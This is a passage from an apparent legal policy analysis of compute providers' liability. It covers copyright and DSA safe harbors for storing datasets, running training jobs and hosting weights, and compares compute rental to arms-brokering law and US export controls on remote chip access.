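A company that hosts millions of files can't check them all. If it were liable for every unlawful file, it would have to inspect everything or turn away customers it didn't know. Full immunity, though, would give it little reason to remove a file even after the victim had pointed it out. As a compromise, safe harbors usually impose no general duty to monitor, but protect the host only if it acts when someone tells it about a specific problem. A host that fails to act loses this protection, but a plaintiff still has to prove that it is liable under ordinary law.

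The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* notes that courts have put the burden of monitoring for infringement on copyright holders. That is reasonable for a public website, where a record company can search for its own songs. But a training dataset usually sits in a private account, which copyright holders can't search and the cloud company has promised not to search. Nobody is likely to send a takedown notice unless an insider talks or the developer publishes its sources.

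### What the three laws require

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, applies only to copyright. As published in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, it protects four activities: carrying data across a network, keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery (caching), storing material for users, and linking to material, as search engines do. Each activity has its own conditions, and for all four the company must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances" and not interfere with standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works.

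The storage harbor matters most to a cloud company. To qualify, the company must register an agent to receive complaints and quickly disable access to material after a proper notice. It must also act quickly if it learns of an infringement without a notice, or learns of facts that make one apparent, which lawyers call "red flags". It can't profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. A company that meets these conditions owes no damages, although a court can still order it to close an infringer's account.

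Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The service doesn't have to take the information down to keep this protection, even if it knew the information was harmful and received complaints. But Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual-property law or federal criminal law, so it can't help in a copyright case. A compute provider might use it against a claim like the hospital's negligence suit over malware.

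The EU's Digital Services Act covers much more. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, its exemptions apply to "any type of liability as regards any type of illegal content", which includes pirated books, defamation and malware. Articles 4 to 6 protect carriers, caches and hosts. To be exempt, a host must not know of illegal activity or content. If someone claims damages, it must also not know of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of either keeps its exemption if it acts quickly. Under Article 7, a company doesn't lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith, and Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor.

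The table shows how well each law seems to fit the three things a cloud company might do for a developer.

| What the provider does | Section 512 (copyright only) | Section 230 (most civil claims, but not copyright) | Digital Services Act (all illegal content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the customer's dataset | Fits | Probably fits | Fits |
| Runs the training job | Probably doesn't fit | Probably doesn't fit | Probably doesn't fit |
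| Hosts the finished weights | Fits, if the weights contain copies | Unsettled, but may fit | Probably fits |

### Storing the dataset

Section 512 protects a company from claims over infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". A developer that uploads pirated books to a rented storage account is directing their storage. A cloud company easily qualifies as a service provider, since the definition includes any provider of online services. The EU law's recitals name cloud computing as an example of hosting. Masnick, who writes about technology policy, observed in August 2026 that cloud services rely on section 230 too, though a court might doubt whether a company "publishes" a file that only its customer can open.

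These safe harbors don't cover material that the provider chose itself, such as a cloud company's own collection of texts that it offers to customers, because no user directed the provider to store it. A company that does a lot with its users' files may also have to defend its claim to the harbor at trial. In *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026), the Second Circuit found that Shutterstock, an online marketplace for photographs, had met most of the conditions, but it left open whether the alleged infringement had occurred by reason of storage at a user's direction.

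Section 512 gives universities extra protection. When a lecturer or a graduate student employed by the university infringes copyright while teaching or doing research, the section doesn't attribute that person's knowledge to the university. So a university can keep its storage harbor even if a professor knows that a dataset on its cluster is pirated. To keep the extra protection, the university must give everyone who uses its network accurate information about copyright law, and must not have received more than two valid notices about the same person within three years.

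### Running the training job

During training, the machines repeatedly read text from storage, copy it into the chips' memory and calculate with it. An author who objects to those copies is objecting to the computation, so it is hard to describe the alleged infringement as occurring "by reason of the storage".

A cloud company could make two arguments that section 512 covers training, and both will probably fail, though neither is frivolous. The first relies on appeals courts in New York and California, which have read the storage harbor generously enough to protect video sites that automatically convert uploads into a playable format. But those sites converted files so that people could watch what users had stored, whereas training uses the files to make something new. The second relies on the section's phrase "an activity using the material on the system", which describes training quite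 well. But the phrase appears only in the conditions, where it describes what the host must not know about, and it doesn't add to the list of protected acts.

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright along the AI supply chain, concludes that the section 512 harbors are unlikely to cover generative AI in most cases. Its reason is that three of the harbors protect material that a user tells a platform to store or transmit, whereas a model's developer picks the training data. This is a good reason to deny the harbors to the developer, but not to the cloud company, because the developer is the cloud company's user. The cloud company would still have difficulty claiming them, because training is computation rather than storage.

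The Digital Services Act raises the same problem. Under its recitals, cloud computing is a hosting service, but the classification of a specific service depends on its technical functions. Article 6 exempts a host from liability "for the information stored". Someone suing over a training run, or over damage done by the resulting model, could argue that the claim does not concern stored information.

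Section 230 probably wouldn't stop the hospital's suit either, because the hospital accuses the cloud company of carelessly supplying chips, not of publishing anything. The company could reply that its chips did no harm until the start-up published the weights, but a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from a modelling website in 2016. A woman alleged that the site knew two men were using it to find rape victims and failed to warn her. The court let her sue, holding that section 230 doesn't bar a claim just because publishing was one of the causes of the harm.

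### Hosting the finished weights

A developer that uploads its weights to a cloud account or a public repository is storing a file like any other. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) suggests that a website hosting models uploaded by users might find it easier to claim DMCA protection, because it neither creates nor selects the models. Whether it needs that protection depends on whether the weights contain copies of the training works. The London court in the Getty case found that Stable Diffusion's weights contained no such copies. If American courts agree, a host may hold no infringing copy. A host that also runs the model has a weaker claim to protection, because no user stored the text or images that the model generates.

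For other kinds of harm, a claim that a repository should have removed a dangerous model resembles claims that section 230 has long blocked. A plaintiff might reply that a model, unlike a social-media post, is a product that does things. Courts have accepted product claims against app companies for their own designs, but a host that had no part in designing a model could fairly argue that those cases are different.

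A compute provider that works closely with a customer on training has a weaker claim to these safe harbors. Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, and it counts anyone who helped develop the information as a provider of it. A cloud company whose engineers helped train a model would therefore be hosting something partly its own. The EU exemption similarly doesn't apply if the customer acts under the host's authority or control, or if the host's active role gives it knowledge of the content or control over it.

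### A notice about pirated books

Suppose an American developer has rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days, as in the earlier example. On the tenth day, a publisher writes to tell the cloud company that the developer is training on pirated copies of its books. A former employee of the developer has told the publisher which storage folder contains the copies.

The folder name matters because a valid notice must give the company enough information to find the copies. The notice must also identify the books, although a representative list can be enough, and include a statement of good-faith belief and a sworn statement that the sender may act for the owner. Mass Law Blog points out that the location is typically a web address, which copyright owners can't supply for training data they can't see. In 2025, the blog reported finding no major AI case that relied on the storage provision. Without a location,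 the publisher's letter would fail, and a court wouldn't treat it as evidence that the cloud company knew of the infringement. A tip from one of the company's own engineers could still count as evidence, because the rule about defective notices covers only those from copyright owners and their agents.

Section 512 doesn't oblige the company to do anything, but to keep its protection from liability for storing the books, it must quickly disable access to the folder. It can do this without opening any files, so it doesn't have to break its promise not to look at content. To protect itself against a claim by the customer, it must also promptly tell the customer that it has disabled access. If the customer sends a counter-notice swearing that the removal was a mistake, the company must restore the folder 10 to 14 business days later, unless the publisher has gone to court by then.

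Taking down a home video for two weeks does little harm, but if 10,000 chips stand idle for ten business days (14 calendar days), the developer loses 3.36 million chip-hours, worth about $6.7 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Yet the takedown might also achieve nothing. By the tenth day, the developer has probably converted the books into tokens and saved them in another folder, and a third of the training is finished, so disabling the original folder wouldn't remove anything from the weights.

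The company may go further and suspend the whole run under its contract. Section 512 protects it when it disables "material or activity" in good faith, which could include a training job. But if the accusation is false, the company has badly hurt a customer over an unverified claim. A sender who knowingly lies must pay for the damage, but the lie is hard to prove. The company could instead forward the letter and ask the customer for an explanation. That is fairer to the customer, but if the reply takes weeks, a court may decide that the company acted too slowly.

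If the company ignores the letter, it loses the safe harbor for storage. A contributory claim should still fail under *Cox*, though a partner that shares the developer's revenue could face a vicarious one. Even a company that meets every condition of the safe harbor is protected only for storing the books. If a court were to find it liable for the training itself, section 512 would not protect it, even if it had disabled the folder.

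In the EU, a notice gives a host knowledge only if it is precise and well supported enough for a diligent company to identify the problem. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) explains that a test of this kind spares platforms a "detailed legal or factual examination" of every complaint. A notice about a folder of novels from a pirate library should pass that test, but an allegation that the developer overlooked a website's machine-readable opt-out might not.

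### Once others have copied the weights

Notice and takedown depends on the host knowing where the offending material is. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) compares a valid notice to a roadmap that tells the host exactly what to remove, but finds no simple equivalent for a generative model. A book's influence is spread over many of the weights, so a host can't delete one book and leave the rest of the model intact. The host would have to remove the whole model or have someone filter the output.

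Filtering works only while someone controls the servers, and a repository that takes down an open-weight model deletes only its own copy. Pirated songs spread in the same way, but software can still recognise a copied song. Fine-tuning changes a model's file, so a search for an exact match will miss it. The cloud company that supplied the computing power for training may have no copy left, so it would have nothing to remove if it received a notice.

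Repositories have tried to make takedown more useful through licences. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Hugging Face has relied on licences to limit how people use models, because a breach can support an ordinary copyright complaint. But the study finds the conditions in the licences that Hugging Face promotes very uncertain, so the repository has to judge difficult cases. A quick takedown may still keep a dangerous model from casual users who don't know where else to look, but it does much less against a determined criminal, who needs only one copy.

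### Is it still worth complying after *Cox*?

Section 512 gives companies a reason to act on notices only if they would otherwise fear being sued. In her *Cox* opinion, Justice Sotomayor warned that the U.S. Supreme Court majority had condemned the safe harbor to "obsolescence", because internet providers no longer faced a realistic risk of secondary liability. Cox's lawyer had agreed at the hearing that the safe harbor would do nothing in future under such a rule. The majority answered that the DMCA only creates defences and had never made anyone liable.

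Google soon gave up the defence in a case that textbook publishers had brought in 2024 over its shopping advertisements for sellers of pirated books. TorrentFreak's *Google Uses Cox Ruling to Kill Last Copyright Claim in Textbook Piracy Lawsuit* reports that a magistrate judge confirmed in April 2026 that Google was withdrawing its DMCA defence in light of *Cox*. *Post-Cox strategy helps Google trim discovery in US publisher suit* (Ritti, 2026) reports that in May the withdrawal led the judge to cancel a sweeping order for Google to hand over evidence. A company that claims the harbor has to show how well it handled complaints, so giving up the defence lets it keep those records to itself. A cloud company accused over a customer's training run might make the same choice.

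*Grecco v. Twitter*, the photographer's case mentioned earlier, shows the risk of ignoring notices altogether. In the ruling of 31 March 2026, the judge also accepted that Twitter might have infringed directly by leaving the photographer's pictures up after he sent notices. Plaintiffs could use this reasoning to avoid *Cox* completely, because *Cox* limits only contributory claims.

Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, expects other judges to look for similar ways around *Cox*, but thinks this one is wrong. He suspects the judge had written most of the opinion before *Cox* came out, and notes that the opinion conflicts with the Cablevision ruling. In June, another California judge rejected a similar argument against YouTube. The theory would also be hard to use against a cloud company that stores a private dataset, because Twitter, unlike such a company, was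 showing the photographs to the public. A repository that keeps offering a model for download after a notice is more similar to Twitter.

Lawyers who advise online companies still recommend complying with section 512. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* points out that the section also protects against claims of direct infringement, costs little to follow and can end a lawsuit early. This is sound advice for a company that stores files, but it gives less reason to investigate training runs, which the safe harbor probably doesn't cover.

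Congress may change these incentives. According to *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*, the head of the US Copyright Office said that *Cox* had left a "hole in the law" and that legislation might be necessary. Bercu (2026) replied in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* that the decision "did not tell ISPs to ignore infringement". One option the Congressional Research Service lists is to make some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory. A mandatory takedown rule would help authors whose books are on public sites, but authors still couldn't report copies in private datasets they can't see.

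### Should compute providers have their own safe harbor?

A new safe harbor could protect compute providers that carry out a fixed set of checks. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* proposes a similar safe harbor for generative AI, with different duties for different roles. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from, developers would curate it and reduce memorisation, and companies that deploy models would filter outputs and handle complaints. Compute providers could have their own duties, based on what they can already see. They might verify who their large customers are, keep billing records, ask for a declaration before a very large training run, and act on specific, credible complaints. In return, they would owe no damages for what a customer's model did.

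The best argument for a safe harbor based on a fixed list of checks is that it would offset the incentive that knowledge-based liability gives providers to avoid learning what their customers do. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act partly does this for hosts, though a host that finds something illegal still has to act on it. A fixed list would also give small cloud companies a standard they could meet without guessing what a jury will later think reasonable. If the list covered only identity, billing and declared purpose, courts would have less reason to push providers into reading their customers' files.

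The main difficulty is that a provider that faces little liability won't pay for a safe harbor. Suppose a provider has 500 large customers, and checking each one costs $10,000 a year, or $5 million for all of them. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, a safe harbor that removed the whole risk would be worth $1 million a year, less than the checks cost, so the provider would decline it. At 1 in 100, the safe harbor would be worth $10 million a year, and the provider would accept. After *Cox*, and given how weak the tort claims are, a company that only rents out machines is probably much closer to the 1 in 1,000 case. To get customers checked, legislators would have to make providers outside the safe harbor more liable or require the checks.

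A bespoke partner would value a safe harbor most, because it faces the most serious claims. It also has the least need for a simple checklist, since it may have seen the model's test results. If verifying a customer's identity were enough to qualify for protection, a partner could approve the release of a model that it knew could write working malware and still not be liable to the hospital. Section 512 and the Digital Services Act withhold protection from hosts that know of a specific problem and do nothing, and a safe harbor for compute providers would need the same exception.

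Even with that exception, some victims would go uncompensated. If the start-up is insolvent and the cloud company completed every check but missed an obvious warning that wasn't on the list, the hospital would have nobody to recover damages from. Under ordinary negligence law, it would at least have a weak argument against the cloud company. Legislators could reduce this loss by requiring providers to carry insurance as a condition of the shield, but insurers would first have to price a risk that nobody yet knows how to estimate.

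## What would arms-brokering law ask of a compute provider?

Arms-brokering law regulates people who arrange weapons deals, even if they never own or touch the weapons. If it covered compute, a provider would have to register with its government, get permission before certain deals and report on its business every year. A government doesn't have to prove that a deal hurt anyone to punish a broker who skips these steps. But the law depends on the broker being able to name both the weapon and the buyer. A compute provider often can't, because the model doesn't exist when the customer signs the contract, and the customer may later publish it for anyone to download.

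### Why governments regulate middlemen

Suppose a dealer in one country finds rifles in a second country for a buyer in a third. The rifles never enter the dealer's country, so its customs officers have nothing to inspect, and the exporting country may see only the paperwork the dealer arranged. Giezendanner, Mensah Sackey and colleagues (2025), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, explain that brokers became a public concern in the 1990s, largely because of high-profile cases from the wars in Angola and West Africa. Most export controls at the time did not mention brokers.

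In a case from 1999, arms dealers told the Nicaraguan government that they were buying rifles for Panama's police. They supplied false purchase orders and false end-user certificates, which state who will use the weapons. A ship, the *Otterloo*, carried the rifles to a Colombian paramilitary group without stopping in Panama.

Overseas hosting also spreads one deal over several countries. Nscale's contract with ByteDance's company Spring involves Britain, Norway, Singapore and China, and none of their governments could see the whole deal from its own records. This is the best reason to look to brokering law for ideas about compute.

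### What Part 129 requires

The American rules are in Part 129 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. That part, *Registration and Licensing of Brokers*, defines brokering as "any action on behalf of another to facilitate" the manufacture, export, import or transfer of a weapon, other military equipment or a military service. The item can be American or foreign, and a single deal is enough to make someone a broker.

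The rules apply to Americans anywhere in the world, to foreigners in the United States, and to foreign companies abroad that Americans own or control. Ownership means holding more than half of the voting shares. The State Department presumes control if Americans hold at least 25% of them, unless one foreign owner holds as much or more. Broad definitions like these worry people who are only loosely involved in the arms trade. According to the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013), 31 parties asked for changes to the department's 2011 draft.

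A broker must register every year and pay a fee, which has been $3,000 since 2025. It then needs approval to broker most foreign weapons, or American weapons on a shorter list that includes firearms, missiles, tanks and warships. In its application, the broker must name everyone involved and give the type, quantity and value of the goods, the end user and the intended use. Approval lasts at most four years.

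Each year the broker must also report all its deals, including who took part and what each earned, or certify that it made none. It generally has to keep its records for five years.

The strictest rule concerns embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. Nobody may even propose a deal involving them without approval, and the State Department's policy is to refuse. Anyone who knows or has reason to know of such a deal must report it immediately. A wilful violation of the rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government can also impose civil penalties of more than $1.2 million per violation without proving that the violation was wilful.

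### Is compute more like shipping or office space?

Part 129 counts financing, insuring and transporting weapons as brokering, but it exempts companies that do nothing else from registration and approval. A shipping line that only carries licensed weapons is exempt, and so is a bank that offers a registered arms dealer an ordinary letter of credit. A bank loses the exemption if it helps arrange the deal or holds title to the weapons. Administrative services, such as translation, hospitality and "office space and equipment", don't count as brokering at all.

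Renting out compute is more like leasing a factory with the machines already in it than leasing an office. A provider that only rents out compute might compare itself to an office landlord, since it provides space and equipment on standard terms and has no say in the customer's business. But people can negotiate an arms deal in any office, whereas a developer can't train a large model without thousands of chips. Part 129 covers help with manufacture, and supplying the machines that make the product seems to be more than an administrative service.

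Shipping is a closer match. It is essential and general-purpose, and the carrier doesn't usually open the containers. But a carrier receives a description of the cargo, though this is sometimes false. Giezendanner and colleagues describe how investigators found rocket-propelled grenades in crates labelled as rock drill parts. A compute provider receives no such description unless it asks for one.

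The rule for banks would be the most useful one to copy. It exempts ordinary services on standard terms but covers a bank that gets involved in the deal. A similar rule for compute would exempt plain rental but cover a provider that acts as a bespoke partner and helps plan the model. Legislators would have to write that exemption, because the existing one lists only finance, insurance, transport, customs work and freight forwarding.

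### How other countries' rules differ

| Rule | What it covers | Does it apply to a country's own nationals abroad? | Finance or transport alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 129 | Military equipment and services | Yes | Counts as brokering, but specialist companies are exempt |
| EU Common Position, 2003 | Military equipment | Encouraged but not required | Not mentioned |
| UK trade controls | Military goods, but not military software | Yes, for the more dangerous goods | Finance is usually exempt, transport is not |
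| EU Dual-Use Regulation, 2021 | Listed civilian technology with military uses, including software | No, for brokering | Exempt |

The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2003/468/CFSP* (2003) requires member states to license each deal that a broker arranges between two countries outside the EU, and to keep records of licensed brokers for at least ten years. States may also set up a register of brokers, but registration can't replace the licence. A British minister made the same point to the House of Lords, according to Hansard (2003), and added that Britain would not make registration a condition of an individual licence. A register only identifies brokers, so a government needs licences to judge what they are doing.

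Article 10 of the *Arms Trade Treaty* is much looser. It requires each member country to regulate brokering under its jurisdiction, but lets the country decide whether brokers must register or get written authorisation. The treaty covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, and doesn't define a broker. Giezendanner and colleagues read the public reports of 70 member countries and found that 53 regulated brokering.

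Britain's arms-brokering rules are stricter for more dangerous goods, as the Export Control Joint Unit explains in *Export controls* (2024). Britain bans almost any involvement in trading cluster munitions or torture equipment, including finance and advertising. Brokers need a licence for small arms, missiles and tanks, and this rule applies to British people wherever they are. For most other military goods, the licence rule applies only to activity in Britain. Legislators could grade compute the same way, exempting plain rental in ordinary cases but not when a provider has reason to believe that a customer is designing a biological weapon.

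In 2012, a London court sentenced the British arms dealer Gary Hyde to seven years in prison. He had arranged for about 80,000 guns and 32 million rounds of ammunition to go from China to Nigeria without a British licence, and had hidden more than $1 million in commission. Arranging the deal without a licence was itself an offence, so prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had misused the guns. Under a similar rule for compute, a provider that supplied a customer without the required licence could be guilty even if the customer's model turned out to be harmless.

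### The EU's rules on dual-use technology

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation is more relevant to compute because it covers civilian technology. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* lists electronics, computers and telecommunications among the regulation's categories.

Under the regulation's EU-wide rule, a broker has a duty only if a national authority warns it that listed goods may be meant for a forbidden use, or if it already knows that they are. If warned, the broker needs authorisation. If it already knows, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. The forbidden uses are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods.

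Member states can set stricter rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 16 of the 27 that also act when a broker has grounds for suspicion. In half of these, including Ireland and Sweden, a broker with such grounds must notify the authority, which may then require a licence. Fifteen states say they have extended the brokering rules to goods not on the EU list. Germany and France have taken neither step, so a provider's duties could depend on where in the EU it is based.

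The brokering rule fits compute badly. It covers deals that move goods from one country outside the EU to another, and rented chips stay where they are. The finished weights may cross a border, and the regulation does cover software, but the developer downloads the weights itself, so the provider doesn't arrange the transfer.

The regulation's rule on technical assistance is a better fit. It defines such assistance as technical support for development, manufacture, testing or "any other technical service", including advice and training given by electronic means. As with brokers, the triggers are an official warning or the helper's own knowledge of a forbidden use. The rule covers help provided from the EU to a country outside it and help that an EU resident provides abroad. It exempts help to certain close allies and the sharing of basic scientific research.

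An authority could plausibly apply this rule to a cloud company whose engineers help a foreign customer use a listed supercomputer to design missiles. Renting out the machines without engineers is less clearly a "technical service". The words are broad enough to cover it, but all the regulation's examples, such as instruction and consulting, involve passing on skill or knowledge. The assistance must also relate to listed goods, unless the member state has extended the rule. Only seven have done so, and Belgium has done so only in Flanders.

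### Where the comparison breaks down

A compute provider usually sells its own service to its own customer, whereas an arms broker brings two other parties together. The closest equivalent to an arms broker is a company that finds spare chips in one country for a developer in another and takes a commission. Such companies could conceal who is renting the chips, so governments may have more reason to license them than the data centers they deal with.

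Most providers would also struggle to complete the application. An EU brokering authorisation covers a set quantity of specific goods and identifies the end user and their exact location. A provider could state that a customer had ordered 10,000 H100s for 30 days, and an official could work out the likely size of the training run. But officials couldn't judge the danger of an untrained model from a description, as they can with rifles. They could still judge a purpose that the developer declared in advance, and refuse if, for example, a customer said it wanted to train a model to design missiles.

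An open-weight release makes the end-user certificate useless. Brokering law is meant to prevent diversion, the transfer of weapons to someone other than the approved buyer. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to divert anything, because everyone is an intended recipient. A government could make developers declare their release plans before they rent chips. That would help if developers are honest, but a developer can change its mind after the run, when the provider can no longer stop it.

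The number of deals is also a problem. Suppose a large cloud company signs 100,000 rental contracts a year and an official needs two hours to review each one. The reviews would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 110 people. If the rule applied only to the 500 largest customers, one official could finish in about seven months. A size threshold would therefore make approval practical, but it would miss small fine-tuning runs.

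Unlike a broker, a provider can still intervene after the deal. A government could therefore approve a rental quickly and attach conditions, such as a duty to report a change of purpose. Conditions would be necessary because a four-year approval, like those under American brokering law, would be long enough for 48 consecutive 30-day training runs, and the last might be very different from the first.

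### What legislators could borrow

Registration would be easy to adapt. A government would learn which companies rent out large clusters and who owns them, without seeing any customer's data. Registration would be most useful if providers also had to keep records that outlast the company. Giezendanner and colleagues describe an American broker, Sweet Analysis Services, that arranged shipments of 35,173 rifles for the Afghan police in 2007. In 2019, investigators documented one of the rifles after Afghan forces seized it during operations against the Taliban. The broker had filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and the investigators couldn't contact it. A small cloud company could disappear in the same way while a model trained on its machines remained in circulation.

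Rules that cover a company's activities abroad would also suit compute, because a provider can otherwise avoid its home country's law by building data centers elsewhere. Giezendanner and colleagues note that some experts doubt such rules can work for arms brokers, since enforcement depends on evidence and cooperation from other countries. Some constitutions don't allow them, and two governments may claim authority over the same deal. Enforcement should be easier against a cloud company than against a broker, who needs no fixed premises. A data center is hard to hide, and the parent company usually has offices, bank accounts and billing records at home. The United States already uses export controls in a similar way to restrict remote access to advanced chips.

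The EU's system of official warnings may be the best idea to borrow. An intelligence agency may know that a provider's customer works for a weapons programme. Once the agency passes this on, the provider needs permission to keep serving the customer, and it can suspend the account without opening any files. A provider couldn't avoid this duty by not inspecting its customers' work. The system works only if the government finds out in time, and a provider would have little basis for contesting a warning that relied on secret intelligence.

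### Training a model for a foreign military

American arms law might already apply to a provider if its customer is training a model for a foreign army. The US list of military items includes software made for listed weapons, so a model built to guide a missile could be on it. Suppose an American cloud company rents chips to a foreign defence contractor that is training such a model, and the cloud company's engineers help get the training software working.

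The engineers' help is the clearest problem, because a separate part of the same regulations requires Americans to get approval before helping foreigners design, develop or produce military equipment. Training a missile-guidance model could qualify as such help. The company would then be providing a military service itself, so the government wouldn't have to show that the company was a broker.

If the company supplies only the chips, the government would probably have to rely on Part 129 and could argue that the company is facilitating the manufacture of a foreign weapon. The company could reply that it is selling its own service, so it may not be acting "on behalf of another", and that training software may not count as "manufacture". It could also claim the exclusion for office space and equipment, although that exclusion seems unlikely to cover a supercomputer.

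Part 129 also excludes help with exporting goods that fall under the Commerce Department's civilian export rules, as AI chips generally do. That exclusion would protect a company that arranged a sale of chips, but it may not protect one that uses chips to help a customer make something on the military list. No published decision appears to settle any of these points.

Whether arms-brokering law applies also depends on the model. An army that trains a general-purpose model to summarise reports or plan deliveries is probably not making a weapon. Microsoft's dispute over the Israeli surveillance unit concerned cloud storage and AI services, which would be hard to describe as making weapons. A developer may also adapt a civilian model for military use after the rental ends, when the provider has no reason to know.

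Whether the provider needs approval also depends on the customer's country. Brokering foreign military equipment destined only for NATO members, Israel, Japan or a few other partners is mostly exempt from approval, although the broker must still register. If the customer were Chinese, the provider would need approval and should expect a refusal. The EU's dual-use rules would cover fewer cases, because they normally apply to a conventional military use only if the customer's country is under an arms embargo.

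A provider that is unsure whether its work is brokering can write to the State Department for an official determination, as the eCFR's *Guidance* explains. The request must describe the work fully, including the type of military item, its estimated value, the end user and the end use. To write it, a cloud company would have to ask its customer for details that it normally promises not to look at.

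## When do export controls make a data center answer for who its customers are?

Since 19 November 2026, a data center outside the United States has needed an American licence to give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other advanced chips. Before that, American law kept Chinese companies from buying such chips but usually let them rent the same chips in a third country. Data-center operators must now find out who their large customers are and who owns them, almost regardless of what those customers train.

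### Why renting was easier than buying

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. Its regulations apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technical knowledge. A company may need a licence to send an item out of the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another (a "re-export"), or to transfer it within a foreign country. The Bureau has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

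A company that rents out remote access to chips doesn't send its customer an item. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that its regulations didn't cover cloud computing capacity, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The Bureau also took the view that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they couldn't download it.

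Whether a developer rents or buys chips matters much less for AI training. A developer that rents 10,000 chips for a month can train the same model as one that buys them, and it can download the weights at the end.

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau confirmed that the rules on sales require a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have bought chips without licences for 18 months before that, although officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed. Under this rule, a seller would need a licence to sell B200s to Spring, ByteDance's Singapore company, but Spring could rent 2,304 of them from Nscale in Norway.

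### Early attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips almost everywhere. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, set quotas for most other countries, and kept blocking almost all exports to countries under an American arms embargo. With fewer chips in places like Malaysia, Chinese companies would have had fewer to rent there. The rule would also have controlled the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

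Industry and allied governments protested the Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis of the November 2026 rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The new rule formally repeals most of it, including the control on model weights.

Also in May 2025, the Bureau warned in guidance that a company may need a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country, and that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans may also need a licence to help with such training in other ways, such as by providing a service. The guidance interpreted existing rules and did not restrict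 ordinary commercial training. Companies could also comply easily by knowing very little, since a cloud company seldom learns what a customer's model is for.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would address this more directly by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to an item as well as its export. It would need approval from the Senate and the president to become law.

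In the same month, the Bureau began to consider licences for selling certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. The conditions included testing in the United States, a limit on sales volume, and evidence that the Chinese buyer would screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The Bureau therefore set customer-screening conditions for some chip buyers before it wrote a general rule for data centers.

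### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Its central provision, § 744.24, requires a licence when several conditions are all met. The table shows how they apply to Nscale's cluster.

| Condition | What it means | Nscale's cluster in Norway |
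|---|---|---|
| Covered items | Advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology | 2,304 B200 chips |
| Transaction | An export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country | The chips are already in place, so the provision on existing services matters most |
| Volume | Access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power | About 83,000,000 TPP |
| Customer | Its own headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo | Spring is in Singapore, but ByteDance is in Beijing |
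| Knowledge | The company knows, or has reason to know, that the other conditions apply | The press has reported who owns Spring |

More than 20 countries are under a US arms embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban on serving Chinese customers.

The licence requirement applies to the chips, not to the rental contract. The Bureau's regulations define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use or end user, so a chip can be "transferred" without leaving its rack when the operator starts using it for a different customer. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the requirement, because the rule applies however small the machine's share of American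 content.

The Bureau's regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The Bureau can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. This is much easier to prove than the intent that the Supreme Court required in *Cox*. A cloud company may owe authors nothing for contributory infringement even if it is certain that its customer is training on pirated copies of their books, but it needs a licence to keep serving a customer that it has good reason to think belongs to a Chinese group.

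The timing of that knowledge determines who needs the licence. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Norwegian operator that plans to serve only European customers. Nvidia doesn't need a licence under § 744.24, because it doesn't know of any restricted customer when it makes the sale. If the operator signs a large contract with a Chinese developer a year later, it has to get the licence.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, data centers and chip exporters must also investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. These checks require more than a name and a credit card, and they go further than the licence test. A French company with a 30% Chinese shareholder does not have a Chinese parent, but the operator still has to look into the shareholder and make sure it doesn't control the company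 in some other way.

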